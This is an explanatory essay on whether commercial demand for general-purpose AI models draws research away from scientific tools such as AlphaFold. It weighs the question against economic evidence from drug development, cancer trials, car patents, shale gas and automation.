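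Suppose there is a 90% chance that the alternative takes over and a 90% chance that someone improves on her work before then. If one period's sales of an improved product count as 1, success with the current technology earns her 1.01 on average. Success with the alternative earns her 0.09, because she gets paid only if the switch happens and nobody has overtaken her. If each later improvement adds 20%, success is worth about 1.12 to society with the current technology and 1.06 with the alternative. She therefore has hardly any reason to work on the alternative, even though improving it is worth almost as much to society.

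This result depends on a patent system in which later inventors pay nothing to those whose work they build on. Acemoglu accepts that royalties on everything built on an invention would solve the problem, but he thinks such a system would be difficult to run, since every laser company would have to pay the heirs of Einstein and Bohr. In his full model, all scientists work on the current technology, and this is inefficient only if a switch to another technology is likely enough.

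Kortum (2012), in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, doubts that people avoid neglected technologies because of fear of replacement. He suggests that good electric cars were slow to arrive because too few people worked on batteries. A larger group would have learned from one another and attracted more researchers. He calls this speculative, but Lensman (2025), in *Essays on Economic Growth and Innovation*, also stresses that firms build up shared knowledge as they innovate, and that this affects which technologies they develop. If Kortum is right, researchers can be more productive in a crowded field, and a neglected field may need a push large enough to make it crowded too.

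New AI models replace old ones very quickly. Zhang and colleagues find that a leading version loses about 96% of its revenue share in a year. However, a company carries data, methods and trained base models into its next version, and its lead in capability shrinks by only about 40% to 50% a year. A laboratory that keeps working on an alternative might therefore still profit when the market arrives. Acemoglu's argument applies most directly to scientific tools that have no buyers yet. AlphaFold, by contrast, had users immediately, but none of them had to pay.

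Acemoglu also describes how differences among scientists can partly remedy the problem. Some are more optimistic about the alternative, are better at it, or prefer it, and their "nerdy" indifference to profit helps everyone else. Firms can have such motives too. A laboratory may want scientific prestige for its own sake, or to recruit people who don't want to spend their careers on a chatbot. But prestige favours feats that the public can recognise. The pursuit of prestige once led companies to pay for special chess-playing computers, when most other specialised hardware was not worth building.

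### Who can charge for the result

Bryan and Williams (2021), in *Innovation*, explain the basic problem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. An idea is expensive to develop but free to copy. Once it exists, the most efficient price is therefore zero, but at that price nobody recovers the cost of developing it.

AlphaFold's database is free to use. Suppose a database like it saves 100,000 scientists $1,000 worth of work each per year. It creates $100 million of value a year and no revenue. Now suppose ten million subscribers each pay $240 a year for a chatbot that is worth $300 a year to them. The chatbot creates $3 billion of value and brings in $2.4 billion. The difference in total value is the market-size effect again. But the two products also differ in appropriability, because the company captures 80 cents of each dollar of value from the chatbot and nothing from the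 database. That difference would push a company towards the chatbot even if both products were worth the same to society.

A company could instead sell its protein predictions or use them to develop its own drugs. It would then keep more of the value, but many academic biologists would not have access to the predictions. Chatbot companies don't keep all the value of their products either, since many people use the free versions.

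The direction of research depends on differences in the share of value that inventors keep. Hopenhayn and Squintani assume equal shares so that they can study crowding by itself. Bryan and colleagues compare the two problems using drug companies' choices in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic. They estimate that 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines under an ideal allocation, and that only 10.2% of that gap would remain if firms earned the full social value of their inventions. Racing therefore did much less harm than firms' inability to collect that value. If AI is similar, the fact that scientific tools are given away free matters more than the rivalry between laboratories.

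General models also benefit from economies of scale, because training costs the same however many people use the model. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of a leading training run at $100 million to $1 billion. Because sales fade so quickly, a version has to reach annual revenue of roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion within a month of launch to repay its training cost. A company can hope for that only if it sells the same model to many kinds of buyer. On OpenRouter, programming makes up half of the use that the marketplace can classify, and the rest ranges from technology questions to role-play and translation. Companies also make several versions from one base model, which spreads the cost further. A narrow tool usually costs much less to train, but buyers in one profession have to cover all of that cost.

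If one model can do twelve jobs well enough, society avoids paying for twelve separate systems, which is a good reason to concentrate research on general models. The argument is weaker when several companies each train a similar model, because society then pays the same fixed cost several times.

### Chips and software

The equipment researchers already have affects which ideas look promising. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications involved. Special chips for neural networks existed but had no consumer market to support them. The popular AI programming languages,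 LISP and Prolog, suited rival methods based on logical rules.

Then researchers found that graphics chips, developed for video games and animation, could do these multiplications in parallel. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Hooker worries that specialised AI chips now make it harder for new methods to displace established ones. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have commercial uses. Capsule networks, an unusual design for computer vision, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers, which may keep their lead over text diffusion, another way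 of generating language, partly because the hardware suits them. It also acknowledges that concentrating on what runs well today can speed up progress.

The hardware lottery doesn't clearly favour chatbots over scientific tools. It favours neural networks over other methods, whatever the network is for, and AlphaFold is a neural network that benefits from the same chips. Hooker's history also suggests that commerce can help science by accident, since gamers paid for the development of the chips that made modern AI possible.

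*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from methods to aims. It describes a "goal lottery", in which researchers adopt a goal because of incentives or luck, without a good scientific or social case for it. Its example is OpenAI's definition of AGI as outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". A laboratory that measures progress this way has little reason to count a free protein database as a step forward. But OpenAI wrote the definition in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so the chatbot market cannot have produced it.

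### Telling a wasteful crowd from a useful one

Laboratories will all build the same kind of system if they are in a wasteful race, but also if they have all correctly identified the best method. The number of researchers, the variety of their papers and the success of general models so far cannot distinguish the two cases. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, researchers crowd onto a problem that really is the most valuable, and the waste comes only from the last to join.

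Too many researchers are working on general models if one more researcher, or another million dollars of computing power, would add much less there than to scientific tools. If the addition would be at least as large, the concentration is justified, even if far more people work on general models.

An interruption at one laboratory would give some evidence. Suppose a leading company lost half its computing power for six months. If its rivals reached the next advance on schedule, much of the company's work was probably duplication. If they slowed down as well, they had been learning from it, as Kortum's argument implies. (They might also slow down because they felt less pressure to compete, so one would need to check whether they had cut their own spending.)

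A funder could test what extra resources achieve for scientific tools by choosing among equally promising projects by lot, giving the winners more staff and chips, and comparing their results with the losers'. To compare that effect with the effect of adding another team on general models, the funder would need a common measure, such as how much sooner scientists finish a given set of experiments. Revenue would not work because free tools earn none.

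## Evidence from drug research

Drug research is one of the best places to test whether research follows the market, because demand for medicines often changes for reasons unrelated to the science. It can grow, for example, because a population ages or a government starts paying for a vaccine. Economists can also count patients, clinical trials and new drugs for each disease.

### An ageing population

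As American baby boomers aged, the market for drugs that young people take shrank and the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used this shift to test whether a growing market leads to more new drugs. They sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories, such as antibiotics and contraceptives, and counted how many the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in each five-year period from 1970 to 2000. Excluding generics, they counted 2,203 new drugs, 442 of which had an active ingredient new to the American market.

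They could not measure the market by sales, because a good new drug creates its own sales. Instead, they calculated a potential market for each category:

potential market = sum over age groups of (share of income spent on the category × total income of the group)

The spending shares came from surveys in the late 1990s, and Acemoglu and Linn kept them fixed for the whole period. The potential market therefore changed only when an age group became larger or richer.

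When the potential market for a drug category grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs rose by about 3.8%, and the number with new active ingredients by about 3.5%. Actual drug use also grew by about 4% for every 1% growth in the potential market, which helps explain why these increases look implausibly large. The number of new drugs therefore rose roughly in proportion to actual use, though this comparison is rough because the new drugs may have caused some of the extra use.

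Some results support the rival explanation that companies went where the science was promising, although the estimates barely change when Acemoglu and Linn account for public research funding in each category. When they let each broad class of drugs follow its own trend over time, the estimate for non-generic drugs becomes too imprecise to be informative. Leaving out antibiotics lowers the non-generic estimate from 3.8 to 1.7, and it is no longer statistically significant. Young people were the main users of antibiotics, and antibiotic research may have slowed for scientific reasons just as the young became a smaller market.

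Companies seem to have introduced drugs with new active ingredients in response to the market they expected five years later. Because a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, they must have started work long before the customers arrived. They could do so because an ageing population is easy to predict. Demand for chatbots surprised companies, so any response to it would have had to start afterwards.

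### Vaccines and early research

*Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) examines three sudden changes in American policy. In 1986 the government set up a fund that protected makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 it recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for the elderly, began to cover flu vaccination. All three changes made certain vaccines more profitable, although they were meant to get more people vaccinated with existing ones.

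Finkelstein used clinical trials from 1983 to 1999 to compare six diseases or groups of diseases that the policies affected with 26 others. The policies added about 1.2 new trials per disease per year to an earlier average of 0.5. For every extra dollar of expected annual revenue, companies spent about 6 cents more a year on developing vaccines. Approvals also rose after seven years or more. The main weakness is that only six disease groups gained from the policies, and they may have differed from the others in ways that affected later research. However, Finkelstein found no sign that research on them was speeding up before the policies began.

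Human trials come near the end of development. At earlier stages, Finkelstein found no clear increase in animal testing or patents. She attributes this to companies already having vaccines "on the shelf" that had become worth testing. But the data on early research are poor, so her result doesn't rule out an effect. Her estimate for company patents is an increase of 0.2 a year against an average of 0.27, which would be large if real.

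Medicare Part D, a later reform that subsidises prescription drugs for elderly and disabled Americans, shows a similar contrast. It took effect in 2006. According to Dubois and colleagues, Blume-Kohout and Sood found that a 1% larger market under the programme produced 2.8% more early-stage clinical trials. In *Market Size and Research*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021) examined the biomedical research that drug development draws on and found no causal effect of market size in the decade after the reform.

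Public funding is a plausible reason. In 2004 the US National Institutes of Health spent $28.5 billion on research, while the main drug companies spent about $40 billion. A scientist with a public grant has less reason to follow the market. Consumer demand for chatbots may therefore have a weaker effect on academic work on scientific tools than on similar work inside companies.

More research on a favoured product isn't always useful. The existing hepatitis B vaccine was already about 95% effective, so Finkelstein considers the extra trials of new ones a waste of roughly $20 million a year. The existing flu vaccine was only 58% effective, and in 2003 the FDA approved a nasal vaccine that was 85% effective in healthy adults. Finkelstein values this improvement at $4.3 billion a year, but her figure assumes that the FDA would later approve the nasal vaccine for the elderly, which it did not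 do in the next two decades.

### A smaller estimate

In *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015) found a much weaker response. They used sales in 14 countries from 1997 to 2007 to estimate each drug's lifetime revenue. To isolate changes in demand that new drugs had not caused, they used population, deaths from each type of disease, and national income. Their main estimate is that a 1% larger market brings 0.23% more drugs with new active ingredients. At that rate, doubling a market would bring about 17% more new drugs, whereas a proportional response would bring 100% more.

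Dubois and colleagues contrast their estimate of 0.23 with Acemoglu and Linn's figure of about 4, but theirs is the response to a 1% increase in revenue rather than in the potential market. After the conversion to actual use, Acemoglu and Linn's figure is roughly 1, still much larger than 0.23. The remaining gap may reflect the different countries and years, or the methods, since Dubois and colleagues had to estimate most of each drug's lifetime revenue from 11 years of sales.

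They also offer an economic reason for the low figure. Suppose companies enter a market until total revenue just covers the cost of developing all the drugs in it. If every drug costs the same to develop, twice the revenue pays for twice as many drugs. A response below 1 therefore implies that additional drugs cost more to develop, perhaps because companies have already made the easy discoveries or because they take on bigger projects in bigger markets. Lower prices from competition don't explain the low figure, because revenue already reflects them.

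With a response of 0.23, one more drug requires about $2.5 billion in additional lifetime revenue. This is plausible, because a new drug cost about $800 million to $1 billion to develop and roughly half of revenue went on production, distribution and marketing. The estimate is not very stable, however. In the 2014 version of the paper, the methods that assume the same response for all diseases gave results from 0.03 to 0.32. Deaths are also an imperfect guide to demand, since many patients live with a disease for decades, and a successful drug can reduce deaths from it. (Pfizer supported the research institute behind the study, and the drug industry has an interest in how research responds to lower revenue.)

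Both studies found that larger markets attract more new drugs, but their estimates of how many differ. If the lower estimate is right, only a very large change in demand would shift research much.

### Trials that outlast the patent

The time it takes to test a drug can matter as much as the number of customers. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file when they discover a compound, so every year spent on trials leaves one less year to sell the drug without competition. For cancer drugs, companies usually have to show that the drug extends life, so the length of a trial depends heavily on how long patients live.

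Budish, Roin and Williams (2013), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, give two examples from prostate cancer. A company paid for a 3-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread, while the publicly funded National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in patients with early, localised cancer.

Suppose a company files for a patent as the trial starts, earns the same amount every year until the patent expires, and earns nothing afterwards. With a 3-year trial it has 17 years of sales, and with an 18-year trial it has 2. If the company values money 5% less for each year it has to wait, the longer trial cuts the drug's value to the company by 92%. Society also loses from the delay, but patients can go on using the drug after the patent expires. If the benefits continue indefinitely and society discounts them at the same 5%, the longer trial cuts their value by only 53%. American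 law can restore up to five years of a patent, which narrows the gap, but managers who care too much about short-term results would widen it.

Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival, and the pattern is striking:

| Type of research | Five-year survival | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent cancer | Very low | More than 17,000 |
| Metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread) | About 10% | Nearly 12,000 |
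| Localised cancer | About 70% | Just over 6,000 |
| Prevention | Not applicable | Fewer than 500 |

This alone doesn't show that companies neglect long projects. Early cancers might offer fewer promising ideas, and even an ideal planner would prefer quick results. Budish and colleagues looked at cancers, mainly of the blood, for which the FDA accepts surrogate endpoints, measurements such as blood cell counts that can show whether a drug is working before researchers know whether patients live longer. Among these cancers, those with longer survival did not receive less research. So trial length seems to matter, though blood cancers may also differ from other cancers in other ways.

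Where patients survived longer, there were fewer privately and publicly funded trials, but the drop was steeper for privately funded ones, as one would expect if companies care about delay more than society does. All six cancer prevention technologies that the FDA had approved relied on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

Budish and colleagues estimate that American patients diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long waits for commercialisation. Valued at $100,000 a year, that is $89 billion. This rough estimate uses cancers with surrogate endpoints to predict what would happen if other trials were shorter. It also includes the full effect of delay, even the part that would discourage an ideal planner. The evidence doesn't show how much of the problem comes from patents and how much from short-term thinking by managers. Low profit on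 prevention may also contribute, since Acemoglu argues that treatments carry higher markups.

Faster approval has its own drawbacks. *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* counts about 194 uses of surrogate endpoints from 1992 to 2019. In about a third of them, the FDA accepted the surrogate for that type of cancer for the first time, often with weak or no evidence linking it to longer life. If researchers rely on a poor surrogate, they may develop drugs that improve the measurement but do little for patients.

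By analogy, competition in AI may favour products that bring in revenue within months over scientific tools that need years of data collection and testing. This is an inference, because Budish and colleagues studied only cancer, and patent life matters less for a chatbot. The analogy also suggests that scientific tools that can be tested quickly would be least affected. AlphaFold's predictions could be checked quickly against measured protein structures, whereas it might take ten years to show that an AI system for choosing which drug to develop works.

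### Paying for neglected research

Governments have tried to get companies to work on diseases that the market neglects. The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 offers tax credits and seven years of exclusive sales for drugs against rare diseases, now defined mainly as those affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. Companies have since won approval for several hundred such drugs, far more than before. Acemoglu and Linn cite work by Lichtenberg and Waldfogel, who found that after the law passed, deaths among people with rare diseases fell relative to deaths among others. This is better evidence of the law's effect than the number of approvals, which might have risen anyway as genetics advanced.

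Critics object that companies can charge very high prices while they are the only seller. They also say companies can divide a common disease into small groups of patients to qualify, or win approval for a rare disease and then sell the drug much more widely. Botox, for example, began as a treatment for dystonia, a rare disorder that causes involuntary muscle contractions, and later became a bestselling wrinkle treatment.

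Drugs for diseases of poor countries need a different incentive, because the exclusive right to sell a drug is worth little if patients cannot pay. In an advance market commitment, donors promise to top up the price of a future product, but they pay only if it meets a set standard and countries want it. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in this way to vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer supplied the first vaccines, and more than 100 million children have received them.

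The scheme was a weaker test of whether such a promise can start new research. Both companies had finished or nearly finished their vaccines when it began, so the money mainly encouraged them to build capacity and supply poor countries. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières objected that too much of it went to these companies, which were already making large profits from the vaccines elsewhere. A cheaper vaccine from the Serum Institute of India qualified only at the end of 2019, and grants had helped pay for its development.

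The vaccine policies Finkelstein studied also had their clearest effect on products that were close to ready. If the same holds for scientific AI, a promise to buy tools would help projects that already have data and a working method, while earlier-stage projects would still need grants.

### Did other diseases lose?

More research on one disease can come from new money or from cuts to other research. Acemoglu and Linn's main estimates do not show which, because they compare drug categories within the same period. Suppose two categories each get 10 new drugs. The estimate is the same whether the first then rises to 15 while the second stays at 10, or the first rises to 12 while the second falls to 8.

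When Acemoglu and Linn leave out the adjustment for changes common to all drug categories, the estimated increase in drug approvals from a 1% larger market drops from 3.8% to 0.2%. This is weak evidence that larger markets mostly moved research between diseases and did little to increase the total, because anything else that held back approvals over those three decades would also lower the figure. Their theoretical model provides no evidence of displacement either, because companies in it can fund any profitable project without taking resources from another.

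Finkelstein examined the question more directly. For the 26 diseases that the policies did not affect, new trials rose from an average of 0.09 per disease per year in 1983–1986 to 0.73 in 1999, and their growth did not change noticeably when the policies began. She argues that displacement was unlikely because extra trials mainly need money and volunteers, and drug companies could get both.

The Covid-19 pandemic was a much bigger shock. Agarwal reports that the number of clinical trials started worldwide was nearly 40% higher in 2020 than in 2019, while the number for diseases other than Covid-19 fell by less than 2%. The share of new trials for these other diseases therefore fell from 100% to about 70%, mostly because the total grew. Some of these diseases may still have lost trials that would have started in a normal year. Lockdowns also disrupted research, so competition for resources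 does not explain all of the small fall.

Cancer may be a different case because the boom has lasted so long. *Comparison of Sales Income and Research and Development Costs* raises the possibility that high returns on cancer drugs have drawn research away from other diseases, and notes that cancer accounted for about half of all drug trials in 2017. But that large share alone is not evidence that cancer research displaced research on other diseases.

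None of these studies tracks individual scientists. A company can pay for another trial more easily than it can find another experienced researcher, and Finkelstein accepts that the supply of scientists may be slow to grow. Displacement is therefore more likely in early research, where her data are weakest. It is also more likely in AI than in vaccine trials if experienced researchers and chips are harder to get than money and volunteers.

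### From drugs to software

Drug companies depend on patents, and they cannot sell a drug until a regulator approves it. A chatbot company can release a product within months and improve it while people use it, so it can respond faster to a change in demand. It also has less protection from rivals, which may push it to spend on the next version of the same product. How much and how quickly drug research responds to changes in demand is therefore a poor guide to how AI research responds.

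Economists can also match drug research to its market more easily, because a drug usually treats one disease or a few related ones. Viagra, which came out of research on high blood pressure and angina, is an exception. In AI, it is normal for research to serve more than one market, and the general-purpose model behind a chatbot may also help a scientist build a narrow tool. Even if demand for chatbots moves researchers as strongly as demand for drugs does, it may therefore take less away from science.

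## Evidence from energy and automation

Most drug studies compare research on different diseases, whose drugs rarely compete for the same patient. Cars are a closer parallel to what critics say has happened in AI, because buyers choose between electric motors and petrol engines, and many carmakers work on both. Economists can therefore see which one a carmaker tries to improve when fuel becomes more expensive, and how much its past work affects that choice.

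### Energy prices and existing knowledge

Inventors may produce more energy-saving devices because energy has become expensive, or because a scientific advance has made new devices possible. Shifts in AI research have the same two possible explanations, demand and technical success. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, tried to separate the two in energy using American patents from 1970 to 1994. He used energy prices to represent demand and patent citations to measure the state of knowledge, since each patent lists earlier patents that it builds on. If later inventors often cite the patents from a particular period, those patents probably gave them more knowledge to build on.

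Popp found that higher energy prices and better existing knowledge both led to more energy-efficient inventions. Leaving out the measure of knowledge distorted the results, so explaining AI research by demand alone could be similarly misleading. But his data cover the United States as a whole, so anything else that changed along with energy prices, such as a recession, could account for part of the effect.

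Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, studied products instead of patents, using the prices and energy use of air conditioners and gas water heaters in Sears catalogues from 1957 to 1993. As energy prices rose, new models used less energy, but the overall rate of innovation did not change. The more efficient models also cost more to buy. Manufacturers seem to have shifted effort from reducing purchase prices to reducing running costs, a small diversion of research within a single product.

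### How carmakers respond to fuel prices

A better test compares companies that face different fuel prices in the same year. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) did this for the car industry in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*. They used records from patent offices in 80 countries, and classed patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as "clean" and patents for internal combustion engines as "dirty". To screen out minor inventions, they counted only those patented in the United States, Europe and Japan. That left 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty inventions between 1978 and 2005, from 3,423 companies and individuals.

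Fuel prices differ between countries mainly because of tax, and carmakers sell in different places. General Motors depends more on American drivers and Toyota more on Japanese ones. Aghion and colleagues calculated an average fuel price for each company, weighting countries by where the company had filed patents in the past. Suppose the United States has a weight of 80% for one carmaker and 20% for another. If American fuel prices rise by 10%, the average rises by about 8% for the first carmaker and 2% for the second. If the first then shifts further towards clean research than the second, a worldwide recession or a general advance in batteries can't easily explain the difference.

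Their equation for clean research is roughly

clean patents = firm's usual level × exp(b₁ ln F + b₂ ln C + b₃ ln D + b₄ ln C* + b₅ ln D* + other factors)

where F is the company's fuel price in the previous year, C and D are its own accumulated clean and dirty patents, and C* and D* are those of other firms in the countries where its inventors work. Because of the logarithms, b₁ is the percentage change in clean patents when the fuel price rises by 1%. The other factors include national income, emissions rules and government research subsidies. A second equation does the same for dirty patents.

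Higher fuel prices led companies to produce more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. The more patents of either kind a company already had, the more of that kind it went on to produce. Companies also did more of either kind of research when their inventors worked in countries where other firms were doing a lot of it, so other firms' research can be part of why a carmaker ends up committed to petrol engines.

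Acemoglu later re-estimated the effect of fuel prices using the same data and a different equation. Over five-year periods, a 1% higher fuel price eventually lowers the ratio of dirty to clean technology by 1.89%. Over ten-year periods, the reduction is 1.23%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

The evidence on the effect of companies' past research is harder to interpret. A company may keep producing clean patents because its earlier work makes the next invention easier, or because its managers have become convinced that electric cars are the future. The equation accounts for lasting differences between companies, but not for managers changing their minds during the period studied. Diminishing returns also work in the opposite direction, by giving inventors a reason to leave a crowded field. Popp, in *They Don't Invent Them Like They Used To*, found diminishing returns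 in energy research, both over time and within a single year.

In a 2010 draft of the car study, Aghion and colleagues reported that higher fuel prices increased clean research most in companies with many dirty patents. If that is right, a long history in one technology does not stop a company from responding to prices.

The labels are also rough, because some "dirty" patents are for fuel injection and other ways of burning less petrol. Aghion and colleagues call these patents "grey" and also analysed them separately. In theory, expensive fuel could increase or reduce grey research, because it makes saving petrol more valuable but petrol cars less popular.

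### Did other research shrink?

In 2005 the European Union began requiring power stations and large factories to hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Because the rules apply to individual plants, they can cover one company but not a similar one. In *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) used this to compare similar companies inside and outside the scheme. The scheme increased low-carbon patents by as much as 10% among the companies it covered, without reducing their other patents, and had no effect on companies outside it. Low-carbon patenting across Europe rose by only about 1%, because the regulated companies accounted for a small share of those patents.

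This is good evidence against crowding out, but the increase in low-carbon patents was small. If a company files 100 patents a year and 5 are low-carbon, a 10% increase in those 5 is half a patent, and a loss of half a patent from the other 95 would be almost impossible to detect. A company may also have room for a small project without cutting anything, but have to make cuts for a very large one.

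American shale gas production increased more than twelvefold between 2007 and 2018 as drilling methods improved. In *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2024) show that research on clean electricity fell sharply at about the same time. Renewable energy fell from 1.9% of American patent applications in 2009 to 0.8% in 2016. Applications by American inventors for clean energy as a whole, including nuclear power and biofuels, dropped 71%, from 2,955 to 860.

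The fall was just as sharp in France and Germany, which do not produce shale gas. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that European inventors sell to the American market, and that Europe's own gas market also changed, partly because of a new pipeline from Russia. But a fall in several countries at once could also have a worldwide cause largely unrelated to gas, such as the steep drop in solar panel prices in those years, so the researchers compare gas prices and patents across 32 countries from 1978 to 2016, allowing for changes common to all countries in a given year. In his 2023 paper, Acemoglu reports that clean patenting surged when gas was expensive and declined once the boom made it cheap.

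The shale gas case is relevant to chatbots because gas was an improvement on coal. In the paper's model of American electricity, the shale boom cuts emissions by about 4.5% in the short run but makes them 30–35% higher by 2100 because it discourages clean research. If energy policy had stayed as it was between 2006 and 2020, the modeled economy would have fallen into a "fossil-fuel trap" and never switched to clean energy. If the Inflation Reduction Act's subsidies are permanent, the switch happens, but late. These results come from simulations that span most of a century, so the fall in patents is much firmer evidence than the trap.

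A good enough chatbot could shrink the market for specialised tools in the same way, even if its maker hired none of the people who build them. This mechanism differs from competition for staff and chips, and the patent counts don't distinguish between the two. Inventors may have left clean energy because gas companies wanted to hire them or because demand for their inventions fell.

### Ageing workers and robots

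When a population ages, factories have fewer middle-aged people to do manual work, so robots become more attractive. Acemoglu describes a study he published with Pascual Restrepo in 2022 that compared countries ageing at very different rates. The faster-ageing countries adopted more robots, filed more automation patents and exported more automation equipment. There was no similar increase in other technologies.

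Ageing is useful for this purpose because it depends largely on birth rates decades earlier, which a later breakthrough in robotics cannot have affected. When Acemoglu and Restrepo used past birth rates to predict ageing, they got very similar results. They also allowed for different trends in countries that began with different incomes, populations and levels of schooling. Still, fast-ageing countries such as Germany and Japan were already strong in engineering. The patent analysis also gives more weight to countries with many manufacturing workers, so a few industrial economies have a large influence on the result.

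Dechezleprêtre, Hémous, Olsen and Zanella studied how wages affect automation. According to Acemoglu, they identified automation inventions from the text of patents and matched the companies that made them with economic data from 41 countries. Higher wages for low-skilled workers led to more automation inventions, and Germany's Hartz reforms, which reduced workers' protection in the early 2000s, led to fewer. Both results match what Hicks predicted in 1932, although something else happening in Germany at the time could also explain the drop there.

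Employers also change which existing machines they use. When the United States ended the Bracero programme, which had brought about half a million Mexicans to work on its farms, economists expected farm wages to rise. Acemoglu cites research by Clemens, Lewis and Postel, who found no noticeable increase, because farmers switched to mechanised methods. Employers can adopt existing machines quickly, but the inventions in the ageing study appeared over decades, and manufacturers could foresee the demand for them.

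### One model for three industries

In a 2023 paper, Acemoglu applies the two-sector model to the data on automation, medicine and cars to see how strongly research responds to incentives and how far the market's choice is from the best one. He estimates path dependence, δ, which ranges from 0 to 1, from how closely the ratio of new patents in two technologies follows the ratio of their existing patents.

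For automation, the estimated δ is 0.23. In the long run, a 1% rise in the ratio of older to middle-aged workers increases automation technology by 1.14% relative to other technology. In the model, this response should equal (σ − 1)/(1 − δσ), where σ is the elasticity that determines whether research follows the larger market. Solving for σ gives 1.69. Similar calculations use fuel prices for cars and the burden of each disease for medicine.

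To judge the market's choice, Acemoglu also needs estimates of each technology's harm and markup. Most of these estimates come from outside the regressions.

| | Automation | Medicine | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run response to a 1% change in the incentive | 1.14% | 0.11% | 1.89% |
| Path dependence, δ | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Elasticity, σ | 1.69 | 1.10 | 2.73 |
| Source of distortion | Harm to workers of 7% | Markups of 46% on prevention, 170% on cures | Climate damage of 13% |
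| Best technology ratio ÷ market ratio | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Gain from correcting it | 1% | 6% | 3% |

These are the estimates for five-year periods. The technology ratio is automation to other technology, cures to prevention, or dirty to clean technology. The gains are percentages of consumption or, for medicine, of health care consumption.

Medical research barely responds to need. Acemoglu finds that a 1% larger disease burden brings 0.11% more research, about a tenth of automation's response to ageing. He measured research by published articles, many of which presumably come from universities. He measured need by years of healthy life lost, whether or not the patients could pay. He also cites evidence that medical research responds to disease in rich countries but not in poor ones. The low figure is consistent with research that responds much more to money than to need.

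### How much depends on the inputs

Acemoglu derives the 7% harm from automation from other estimates. People who lose a job typically earn about 15% less afterwards, and he takes this as the amount by which their wage exceeded the true cost of their time. He multiplies it by the effect of robots on employment in American local labour markets. If only half of workers earn such a premium, the harm falls to 3%, the best technology ratio rises from 82% to 91% of the market's ratio, and the gain from correcting the market falls from 1% to 0.2%.

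Statistical choices affect the result even more. Many countries have no automation patents in some periods, and one common way of including these zeros lowers the best ratio to 40% of the market's. Using only the rich countries of the OECD lowers it to 34%. The uncertainty in δ also has a large effect. If δ is 0.5, about two standard errors above the estimate, and the initial response to ageing is the same, the best ratio is 67% of the market's. If δ is 0, it is 87%.

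In medicine, Acemoglu had no suitable data for comparing research on prevention with research on cures, so his regressions cover 279 diseases in 193 countries and estimate how easily research moves between diseases. He then assumes that it moves between prevention and cures in the same way. The markups come from the accounts of listed companies, which he classified as mainly preventive or mainly curative even though many sell both kinds of product. As a check, he set markups aside and compared the health benefits per dollar of 71 medical technologies. The benefits were about 60% higher for prevention, which again implies that the market favours cures too much. On this measure, the best ratio is 58% of the market's, and the gain is 18% instead of 6%.

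For cars, the answer depends on whether climate damage outside the United States is counted. Acemoglu uses an estimate that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $185 of damage worldwide, but counts only the 14% that falls on the United States, or about $26. Counting all the damage raises the harm from 13% to 94%, and the best policy is then to give up nearly all dirty technology. The calculated gain is 13.74, in units where 0.01 means 1% of consumption. Taken literally, that is equivalent to a nearly millionfold increase in consumption, so the approximation is clearly invalid here.

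In all three industries, δσ is below 1, which implies that a temporary push wears off. This result is weak evidence because the formula Acemoglu uses to find σ assumes that research continues in both technologies, and it gives a δσ below 1 for any δ below 1. The low values of δ are the useful evidence. With the car industry's δ of 0.19, permanent lock-in would require a σ above 5, which seems high even for two kinds of engine.

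That value of δ may be too low, however, because each carmaker appears in only about four periods. Economists who compare a company with its own average over so short a time tend to underestimate the influence of its past. Acemoglu asks readers to treat the results with "ample caution". The results support the view that markets can misdirect research by a large margin, but any estimate of the error in a particular industry is little more than a guess.

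### Which findings apply to AI

Across these industries, companies do more research on a technology when they expect it to earn more. The effect appears with fuel taxes, carbon permits, wages and ageing, which depend little on scientific progress. Past research also influences what companies work on, especially in the car industry. AI companies probably respond to expected earnings too, so the first part of the critics' claim, that commercial demand moves research towards general systems, is plausible even without AI data, but these studies can't show how large that shift is.

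Suppose general-purpose models had a market ten times as large as narrow scientific tools, and everything else about the two were equal. Acemoglu's three sets of estimates would then lead to very different results:

| If AI research behaved like | Technology ratio, general to narrow | Share of researchers on general models |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.3 | 56% |
| Automation | 14 | 88% |
| Cars | About 3,900 | Over 99% |

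With the ten-year estimates for cars, the ratio is about 230 instead of 3,900. At the extremes, chatbots either hardly affect the toolmakers or leave almost none of them.

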